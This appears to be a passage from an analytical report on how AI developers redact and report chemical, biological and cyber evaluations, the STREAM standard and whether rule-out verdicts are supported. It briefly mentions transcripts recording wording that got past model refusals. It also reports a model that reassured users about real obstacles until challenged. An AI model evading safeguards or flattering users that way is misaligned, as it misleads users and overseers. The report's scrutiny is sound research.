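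Almost every reason for secrecy can apply to a transcript. A record of a model helping a virologist to plan an attack may contain hazardous biology, the wording that got past the model's refusals, private test questions and details that identify the virologist. Even so, a developer can usually publish an excerpt or a summary. In its review of the August risk report, Claude criticised Anthropic for redacting one incident in full when the company could have published a more general account. Claude rated that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review carries limited weight as an independent opinion because Claude was assessing its own developer, a conflict it acknowledged.

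In a biology evaluation, "protocol" can mean two things. A laboratory protocol is a set of instructions for an experiment, and if the experiment involves a dangerous pathogen, the case for withholding it is about as strong as any in this field. A test protocol describes how the evaluators ran the test, including how long participants had, which tools they could use and how graders marked them. The Forum would publish an outline of the test protocol and share the rest with specialists. A developer that withholds even the outline has to rely on a reason meant for laboratory protocols.

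### Why silence does not always mean bad news

Even if there is a good reason to withhold a result, a reader cannot tell whether it was the developer's actual reason. Economists have studied a similar problem since at least 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can choose whether to reveal it. They concluded that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who reveals nothing, a conclusion now usually called the unravelling result. What follows applies their argument to AI.

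Suppose that 100 developers each hold a safety grade, that the grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a developer can publish its grade or withhold it but cannot falsify it. If no one publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average grade, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, the average among the rest is 25, so developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too, and the average falls again. This continues until only the developers with the very lowest grades have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer that a withheld grade is a very low one.

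The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that readers can trust what a developer publishes, and that they know the developer has a grade to reveal. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in 1985. In Dye's model, investors cannot be sure whether a company's manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none. Readers face the same difficulty when a card contains no chemistry results.

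The logic is the same if some developers have results but cannot publish them. Suppose a quarter of the 100 developers are under a legal or security restriction unrelated to their grades, and readers cannot tell which ones. The other 75 will publish only if their grade is higher than the average among the silent developers, which puts the cut-off at about 33. The 50 above the cut-off publish, and the 25 below it stay silent. Since the 25 restricted developers are silent too, a silent developer is equally likely to be restricted or to have chosen not to publish.

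In general, if a share *q* of developers cannot publish, the cut-off *t*, as a fraction of the scale, is the point at which a grade equals the average among the silent:

*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*], which gives *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

When *q* is zero, the cut-off is also zero and the original unravelling result holds. Surprisingly few legitimate cases are enough to break it. If only one developer in 100 is under a restriction, the cut-off is about 9, so roughly the worst 9% of the others can withhold their results without readers being able to tell them apart from the restricted developer. Because some developers have real biosecurity reasons for withholding results, it is wrong to treat every withheld result as damning, but this also helps developers with no such reason to conceal bad results.

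### How much should a withheld score change a reader's mind?

A reader of a real card needs an estimate and not only a direction. Suppose that before opening the card, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is above a capability threshold. Suppose also that the developer withholds the score 80% of the time when a model is above the threshold and 40% of the time when it is below. For 100 such models, the numbers would be:

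| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Score withheld | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Score published | 6 | 42 | 48 |

The reader finds that the developer has withheld the score. Of the 52 models with withheld scores, 24 are above the threshold, so the chance that this model is above it rises from 30% to 46%. That is a substantial increase, but the model is still slightly more likely to be below the threshold.

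Now suppose that the developer withholds 80% of scores whether the model is above or below the threshold. It withholds 24 scores from the 30 models above and 56 from the 70 below, so 30% of the 80 withheld scores come from models above the threshold. A withheld score therefore gives the reader no reason to move from the original 30% estimate, even though this developer withholds more scores overall than the first.

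The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. A developer that withheld only 8% of scores above the threshold and 4% of those below it would also raise the reader's estimate to 46% whenever it withheld a score. The question to ask about a redaction is therefore whether the developer would have removed the same passage if the result had gone the other way.

The percentages here are invented. A reader of an actual card has to guess them, though the developer's past behaviour offers some help. A developer that volunteers embarrassing findings probably does not withhold all its bad news, which lowers the first rate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A company could publish its moderately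 bad news and withhold the rest, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from candour.

The two rates can differ even when a developer withholds results in good faith, to protect the public. A developer that followed the Frontier Model Forum's advice would publish freely when a model did poorly on a dangerous task and publish less when it did well, as in the first example. Readers, including attackers, could still infer that a missing score was a sign of danger, so the omission would create some of the attention hazard it was meant to prevent.

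A commercial redaction can hide evidence of risk when the trade secret is itself that evidence, as it is for the speed of Anthropic's research. In biology, readers can often reasonably ignore commercial redactions, because a company wants to hide its training methods whether or not a model is dangerous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with what METR disclosed about the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. The missing qualification points towards higher risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was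 low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Fixing the rule before the result

If the problem is that developers decide what to withhold based on the result, a developer can avoid much of it by deciding beforehand. Before running a test, it could announce that it will publish the score, the number of attempts and the threshold, and that it will withhold the questions and transcripts. Readers could then infer nothing from a missing transcript, because the developer would have withheld it whatever the result. If the score were missing, though, they would know that the developer had departed from its own rule.

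Such a rule will sometimes require a developer to publish a number it has good reasons to keep private, and at other times to withhold a harmless transcript that would have reassured people. An exception for severe hazards is probably unavoidable, but the developer can limit the damage by defining the exception in advance and marking each use of it. Anthropic's four grounds for redaction partly do this, since they are based on the kind of information and not on whether the result is good or bad. But the company may add other grounds, and it decides case by case whether to use the existing ones.

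The proposal that reassuring claims should come with more evidence ties disclosure to the result, but it conflicts with this less than it seems to. Developers normally publish the verdict, so a reader doesn't have to infer from a missing score whether the model is above the threshold. The reader still has to judge whether the verdict is right. Missing details matter less when the developer says the model is above the threshold, because an error would usually be on the side of caution and the reader can accept the safeguards. When the developer says the model is below the threshold, withholding the details leaves the reader without the evidence for the claim that matters most.

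The unravelling argument would partly apply again if there were a strong norm of openness about rule-out claims. Suppose that one such claim in ten is unsound, and that developers withhold the supporting evidence for 80% of unsound claims but only 20% of sound ones. Withheld evidence would then raise the chance that a claim is unsound from 10% to about 31%. Developers with good evidence would therefore have a reason to publish it, as sellers of better goods do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

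All of this depends on somebody noticing when a developer breaks its own rule, which readers of the public version usually cannot do. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted text of each risk report with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These employees can see whether the redactions remove bad news more often than good.

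## How complete are published chemical and biological results when scored against a standard?

Readers of a redacted card can compare what remains with a list of what a card should contain, even though they cannot see what the developer removed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list for chemical and biological tests. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include two each from METR, SecureBio and GovAI (a research organisation that studies AI governance), and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. SecureBio also designs some of the tests that developers report, so it has a stake in how developers describe those tests.

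The first version, published in August 2025, applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
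| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested; which safeguards were active; prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Number, qualifications and scores of the human participants, and the time they had; or why there is no human comparison |
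| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

### How the grading works

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For the human baseline, the minimum is to state the number of participants and their qualifications, and the fuller requirement adds how the developer recruited them. A report earns 1 point for meeting the minimum and most or all of the rest, 0.5 for meeting the minimum alone, and 0 otherwise. No test is scored on all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a report must either describe a test's human baseline or explain why there is none.

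Graders count only what appears in the document they are grading. If a benchmark's original paper gives expert scores but the system card omits them, the card gets no credit for them. The rule saves readers from searching other publications, but it can lower the score of a company such as Google that spreads its account over several documents.

The points measure only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can comply even if its tests or risk assessment are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

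A developer that cannot safely publish some detail can still get full marks if it leaves the detail out, shows it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party in the report. Often a partial redaction is enough. The standard's model example of a test question blacks out the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced but keeps the structure of the task. It also gives the approximate number of words missing from the sample answer and the question's difficulty, which is about average.

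This provision matters most for elicitation. Full marks require example prompts if possible, limits on computing and a description of any data used for extra training. The Frontier Model Forum would restrict much of this information to trusted networks, so a developer that followed its advice would lose marks under STREAM unless an outside body attested to the work. McCaslin and colleagues want that body to attest that the elicitation was rigorous, not just confirm that it received a file.

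### Three reports from spring 2025

Two months after the STREAM standard appeared, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

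For most tests, two of the three authors graded the report separately, then all three discussed the differences and occasionally voted. They sent the results to each company's safety team for comment before finalizing them. One analyst did the first grading of the Gemini report alone. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

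The reports did fairly well as a group. Of the 23 criteria counted in the study, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. No single test came close to that combined total.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3: troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3: long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
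| Claude Opus 4: its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results from a version of SecureBio's virology test, but they left out different things. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues call such gaps "low hanging fruit" because each company could fill them by copying a competitor.

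All three companies failed seven of the criteria. None of them published a sample question, described elicitation in full or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had set thresholds internally, but a reader could not tell what combination of results would have led to a higher rating. The missing sample questions mattered most for private tests. Anthropic described one such test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of weaponisation, which could have tested anything from recalling facts to planning.

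Leaving out baselines can change a reader's impression of a model's abilities. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not whether the new model was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. Their comparison is much more informative than Google's chart, although it favors Gemini on the virology test because the experts took a harder version.

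### One test, criterion by criterion

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench asks a model to find errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on it, against a mark of 36.4%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies, summarises how the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, described the same test. A STREAM grader would read a single card in full, but the facts from these two cards show what several of the criteria require.

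| Criterion | What OpenAI has published | What full marks also require |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a score | A mark of 36.4% | What a score on each side of the mark shows, and whether OpenAI set the mark before the test |
| Number of questions | 52 protocols with three questions each, so 156 | Nothing, if the model answered the whole set |
| Effect of safeguards | Astra's score with refusals counted as failures and as successes | How hard the testers tried to get past refusals |
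| Human participants | 12 people with PhDs | Their fields, and how OpenAI recruited them |
| Human performance | The score at the 80th percentile | A measure of uncertainty, and any difference between the human test and the model's |

Readers can work out some of these details from others. Astra's score rises from 48.4% to 63.5% when refusals count as successes, so it must have refused about 15% of the questions, or 24 of the 156 if it was given the same set as GPT-5.5. It answered about 57% of the remaining questions correctly.

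The number of questions also gives a rough idea of the score's uncertainty. If the 156 questions were independent and Astra answered each once, the 95% margin would be about 8 points either way, and the whole range would be above the mark. But the questions come in threes, with each set about one protocol, so answers within a set are probably related. In the extreme case where a model gets all three right or all three wrong, the test is equivalent to one with 52 questions, the margin grows to about 14 points, and the range includes the mark. The mark is uncertain too, because the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third- or fourth-best score, and one more strong participant could move it.

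This uncertainty doesn't undermine OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High, because that decision was precautionary. It would matter much more for a model that scored just below the High threshold.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute covers more companies than Reed and colleagues did, but in less depth. One of its indicators records what each company disclosed about its dangerous-capability tests. A panel of experts gives each company a single grade for risk assessment based on this indicator and five others, so the disclosures aren't graded separately. The other indicators cover matters such as elicitation, outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws.

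The first two columns of findings in the table come from the chemical and biological entries in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 and November 2025 indicators. The last column shows the grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) alongside those of July 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | Risk-assessment grade, July 2025 and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
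| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: high detail, at least ten tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5: methods and baselines; no tests of chemical risk | C+, C+ |
| OpenAI | o3: moderate detail, four tests | GPT-5: five tests of its own, plus SecureBio's | C, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: moderate detail, three public benchmarks | Same model: below the alert threshold | C−, C+ |
| Meta | Llama 4: minimal detail, no numbers | Llama 4: tests mentioned, but no methods or scope | D, D+ |
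| xAI | Grok 3: none | Grok 4: four benchmarks with numbers, no risk classification | F, D− |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | GLM-4: none | GLM-4.6: no chemical or biological tests described | F, F |
| DeepSeek | R1: none | R1: none | F, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | Qwen3-Max: none | Not covered, F |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, F |

The widest gap is between companies that describe their tests and companies that describe none. A card with no chemical or biological tests contains almost nothing that can be scored against STREAM. Reed and colleagues left out companies that published too little, so their figures describe the more open companies in the industry.

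For July 2026, the institute records more kinds of evidence from the three leading companies. Google's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes early results from a laboratory trial of uplift run by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories. According to the entry, Google changed the model after the final round of tests but described the changes. STREAM has a criterion for this case, and for full marks the developer must also estimate how far the released model's abilities differ from those of the tested version. Anthropic's entry for Claude Opus 4.7 lists nine biology experts and two chemistry experts as red-teamers, which improves on Sonnet 4.5, though the chemistry panel is still very small.

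### Whether reporting has improved

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Version 1 of STREAM still seems to be current, and no STREAM grading of a 2026 card appears to have been published, so the later evidence is indirect.

Four companies' risk-assessment grades rose between July 2025 and July 2026, and no company's grade fell. This is weak evidence that reporting improved, because the reviewers choose their own weights for the six indicators and the panel's members changed. The institute also assumes that company documents are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't cover the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the autumn.

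According to the institute's page references, OpenAI's biology and chemistry section grew from four pages for o3 to five for GPT-5 and eight for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's shrank from 16 pages for Opus 4 to 12 for Sonnet 4.5 and 11 for Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.5 pages include the kind of detail that Reed and colleagues had called easy to add. For one test of protocol troubleshooting, for example, OpenAI reports that it used 108 questions and that the baseline came from 19 people with PhDs.

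OpenAI has also made progress on the hardest criterion, since the Astra card identifies at least one kind of evidence, laboratory uplift studies, that could change the High verdict. There is less sign of progress on sample questions, although OpenAI could publish a single redacted example from its private tacit-knowledge test with little risk, because one question can hardly contaminate a model's training.

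Outside evaluators sometimes report more than developers do. In a 2026 report on an unreleased model, SecureBio stated which of two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) it had tested, how much reasoning it had allowed and what form the answers took. It also corrected other models' scores for refusals. This made a large difference for two models, which had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests and did better than the new model after the correction. SecureBio bases its practices on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. These details would raise a developer's STREAM grade only if the developer reproduced them in its own card.

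Cyber reporting has no established equivalent of STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cyber, but no such edition seems to exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies on how to analyse risk, including describing the stages of an attack and setting thresholds, rather than how to report tests. General standards fill part of the gap. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to name each benchmark and give the score, the metric and how they prompted the model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its data and methods. A hacking test reported to those standards would be easier to interpret than many in current cards, but neither standard is designed around a capability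 threshold as STREAM is.

### What a good grade can hide

A thorough report can describe a poor test. OpenAI reported using the single-answer version of the virology test for o3, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI could not have flagged that its method differed from the one SecureBio recommended, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

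Cyber tests have the same weakness. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust the benchmarks. But if Slater is right, a developer could report its results on one of them flawlessly and still reveal little about what its model can do to a real network.

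Authors can also tailor their reports to the listed criteria. McCaslin and colleagues anticipated this and replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independent had checked the answer key. Some criteria are still easy to meet without doing the underlying work. A developer that uses a model to grade answers and never checks it against human graders can get full marks by briefly explaining why it didn't. A developer whose staff had one afternoon to consider the results would get the same score for reporting that as one whose staff had a month, although the disclosure is useful to readers.

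Totals are also a poor summary because every criterion carries the same weight. A report that omitted only the meaning of its scores would lose a single point, yet readers could not interpret its results. Knowing which items are missing is more useful than knowing the total.

STREAM also grades only the tests that appear in the report, so it can favour a developer that leaves a test out, as a count of redactions can. The interpretation criteria reduce this problem by calling for any other important evidence behind the verdict, but graders do not deduct points for a subject that a developer never tested. In the three reports from spring 2025, the only chemistry benchmark named was part of Google's set.

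STREAM's restriction to benchmarks may now be its most serious limit. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on uplift trials, where researchers often have to substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one and cannot be sure how much the substitution changes the result. The standard does not cover expert red-teaming at all. But Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 largely on human testers' reports about an earlier model, so even a perfect STREAM grade for that card's benchmarks would leave most of the evidence for the verdict ungraded.

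## Do the published results support the conclusions drawn from them?

A developer can describe every test in full and still draw a conclusion that the results do not support. The risk is greatest when the developer claims to have ruled out a capability, because it asks readers to infer from the model's failures that the model lacks that capability.

### The steps of a rule-out argument

A rule-out claim (that a model lacks a dangerous capability) rests on two premises. The first is that the model would score at least *T* on the test if it had the capability, and the second is that it scored less than *T*. The conclusion follows from these premises, so a reader who doubts it has to doubt one of them. A reader can check the second with only the score and the value of *T*. The first is a judgement about what the test shows, and most disputes over rule-out claims are about that judgement.

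For the argument to work, a developer has to supply five things:

1. A stated threshold: what the model would have to be able to do, and which score on the test corresponds to that.
2. A result below the threshold, by a wider margin than luck could explain.
3. A test hard enough to matter. If every recent model passes, the test can no longer clear any of them. It must not be harder than the real task either, or a dangerous model could fail it.
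4. Adequate elicitation, so that a low score reflects the model and not the testers' tools or patience.
5. A statement of what result would have changed the verdict.

Most verdicts on whether a model is dangerous depend on several tests. A developer can set a threshold for each test without saying whether a model has to reach one of them or all of them to count as dangerous. Readers then cannot tell whether the verdict followed from the results or would have been the same regardless.

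Developers sometimes defend the first premise openly. In its 2025 card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic argued that consistent success on one group of hacking challenges was "likely a minimum requirement" for giving meaningful help with real operations. It reasoned that real systems usually run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated intrusion. Because the card gives this reasoning, readers can judge whether they agree with it.

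### The verdicts of spring 2025

The passage comes from a footnote in a much more critical analysis, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on their latest models. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. His main complaint was that the companies reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that the models were safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

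OpenAI's conclusion about o3 in biology is the clearest case. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have earned them a High rating. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was nearly saturated, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat the human experts. These scores do not prove that o3 could guide a novice through laboratory work, since such tests leave out much of what goes wrong in the lab, but they give no reason to think that it could not. OpenAI must have had some other reason for placing its models below the High threshold, and Stein-Perlman found no explanation of it.

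The results published for Gemini 2.5 Pro do little to support the reason Google DeepMind gave for its verdict. The company said the model did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks to a weapon. That sounds like a finding from open-ended red-teaming, which the company mentioned but did not report. It instead reported six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought that the model was weaker than an expert, that it would be safe even if it were stronger, or both. The first reading no longer held once Reed and colleagues found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests. The second may be right, but if so, the six scores provide almost no support for the verdict.

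Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" and released it without the ASL-3 safeguards. The card included thresholds for many tests, but according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic mostly did not say what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. He also called two of the thresholds, for an uplift trial and a set of questions on bioweapons, "absurd". Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Opus 4 may be dangerous and a less capable model could be dangerous too.

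A developer can keep using a test to rule out a capability after the test is no longer valid for that purpose. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the new models were below the threshold on the same test and did not mention the earlier warning.

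The cyber verdicts had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models were not dangerous partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but it did not say what success rate would count as sufficient. Deep Research, the company's tool for long research tasks, solved 70% of the professional set without using the internet. This result would support OpenAI's verdict if the threshold were 90% but contradict it if the threshold were 50%.

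Anthropic named two kinds of simulated network attack as its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. On the first, Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. On the second, Anthropic gave no numbers in the card and wrote only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Stein-Perlman concluded that Opus 4 must have done very well. If Opus 4 did better even on the two networks that Sonnet 3.7 had passed, Anthropic must have been using a finer measure than pass or fail, such as the number of stages completed or the share of successful runs, so it probably had a figure it could have published.

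Not all of these conclusions were wrong. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, and objected only that the company gave no thresholds. Stein-Perlman also allows that the companies may have had good reasons for some of their unexplained choices, but argues that outsiders could not tell which conclusions were well founded and which were right only by luck. Another criticism is that the companies' elicitation was weak, which would make even a clearly stated threshold unreliable.

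### How much can a few failures show?

If a developer reports that a model failed in every attempt to break into a simulated network, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts.

If the model's true success rate is *p* and its *n* tries are independent, the chance that it fails all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a result as very unlikely if its probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A model with a true rate above this would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one success, so the developer can reasonably exclude higher rates but not lower ones.

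| Tries, all failures | Highest true success rate still compatible with the result | Chance that an attacker with that rate succeeds at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

A model that failed ten times out of ten might therefore succeed about a quarter of the time, though its true rate is probably lower, since 26% is the top of the range. Readers need the sample size to judge how reassuring "the model never succeeded" is, because the phrase reads the same after ten tries as after 100. The last column matters because attackers can try again. If an attacker gets as many tries as the testers had, however many that is, a test with no successes is compatible with a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds at least once.

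The calculation is also too favorable to the developer because it assumes that the tested tasks resemble those an attacker would face. Ten attempts at a single network are weak evidence of performance on other networks.

When a model succeeds at some of the challenges, its true success rate could be even higher. If the three medium challenges that Anthropic gave Opus 4 were a fair sample of challenges of that difficulty, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate as high as 86%. Three challenges are therefore too few to serve as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, though the result doesn't show that Opus 4 was that good.

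How a developer analyses its results can matter as much as how many it has. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI ran a trial to see whether the model helped students and experts plan a biological attack, and scored five parts of the task separately, from thinking of a threat to releasing it. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five parts and students did better on three, according to Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect, because it treated the five parts as separate experiments and lowered the significance threshold from the usual 5% to 1%. Under that threshold, a result that chance would produce 3% of the time would not count as significant. Chan argues that the five parts belong to one task, and that adding them together gives a significant effect for people with some expertise.

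OpenAI's correction is standard practice for researchers who test many hypotheses and want to avoid reporting a chance result as a discovery. But when the aim is to rule out an effect, the more serious mistake is to miss a real one, and a stricter test of significance makes that more likely. Even without the correction, a non-significant result would not show that there is no effect, especially in a small trial.

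### Does Anthropic's CB-2 verdict follow from its tests?

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as CB-1, so the dispute was over whether they had reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon. The Mythos 5.1 card from September sets out the evidence at length.

Anthropic used two automated tests for CB-2, both run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on unpublished data. In the first, Mythos 5.1 studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of their scores and the best score. Over eight attempts, the model's average was above the 75th percentile on both prediction and design. Its average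 for prediction was also above the 90th percentile, and one attempt beat the best human. In the second test, the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. The threshold was the score of a widely used protein model applied in a simple way, and Mythos 5.1 scored higher.

The model therefore scored above at least one mark on each test. Only a failure would have supported the verdict, so neither test can rule out CB-2. Anthropic acknowledges this, since it treats such tests as necessary but insufficient.

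OpenAI tested Astra on a similar task with virus shells, and Astra missed the company's pass mark. The two companies scored the task differently, so the results do not show which model is better. A pass mark also means little by itself, since one model passed, the other failed, and each ended up below its developer's upper threshold.

Mythos 5.1 got one low score in biology, on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for one of the ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" level required all ten. But the test concerns known weapons, and Anthropic plans to drop it because the scores may not reflect whether the designs would work.

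With the automated tests unable to settle the question, the verdict depends on people's experience of the model. Anthropic does state the weaknesses that it considers disqualifying, and there are four:

- Weak ideas and design. The model recombined published knowledge reliably but rarely proposed anything reviewers found new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- Poor strategic judgement. It accepted the user's framing, reassured people about real obstacles until they challenged it, and overlooked how errors build up over a long programme.
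- Unreliable accounts of the literature. It almost never invented a citation but occasionally misreported what a cited paper had found.
- Poor technical calibration. It gave guesses as firm estimates and drew up plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

This list is much more than the 2025 reports offered. A specialist can dispute it, and another developer can look for the same faults. But it gives no level at which each fault would stop being disqualifying, and its only quantities are "rarely", "occasionally" and "tended to". Some of the faults would be easy to measure. For example, a tester could check 200 of the model's statements about cited papers and compare the error rate with a specialist's, since specialists misremember papers too.

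The closest thing to a numerical threshold is a 4 on the experts' uplift scale, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet put a model at that level, which is relevant because CB-2 is about replacing such people. But only three chemists took part, and the absence of a 4 among their scores is compatible with as many as 63% of similar chemists giving one. It is also unclear whether a single 4, or a median of 4, would have changed the verdict.

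The argument also depends on who the weaknesses would stop. Anthropic found that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward. The well-resourced team that CB-2 describes would probably include people able to challenge the model. Anthropic adds that better prompting and tools partly remedy the faults, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain. For such a team, most of the argument therefore depends on the first weakness.

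One exercise in the card points the other way. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered strain of a fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. That is uncomfortably close to the substitution described in CB-2, but it falls short because the work was defensive and stayed on paper, and because a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily a world-leading expert. All five teams also had the model, so the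 exercise cannot show how much it contributed, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

Elicitation also adds some doubt, because the red-teamers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, but it found similar ones in the final version and kept its verdict with modestly less confidence.

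### A threshold whose wording changed

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026 and calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on a model that assists "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new text requires a model that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish.

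The difference between the two descriptions could change a verdict. A model that considerably speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone on it would seem to fit the earlier description better than the current one. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 suggests that this is a real possibility. In it, Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the new wording, which is more specific and so easier to test. But verdicts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

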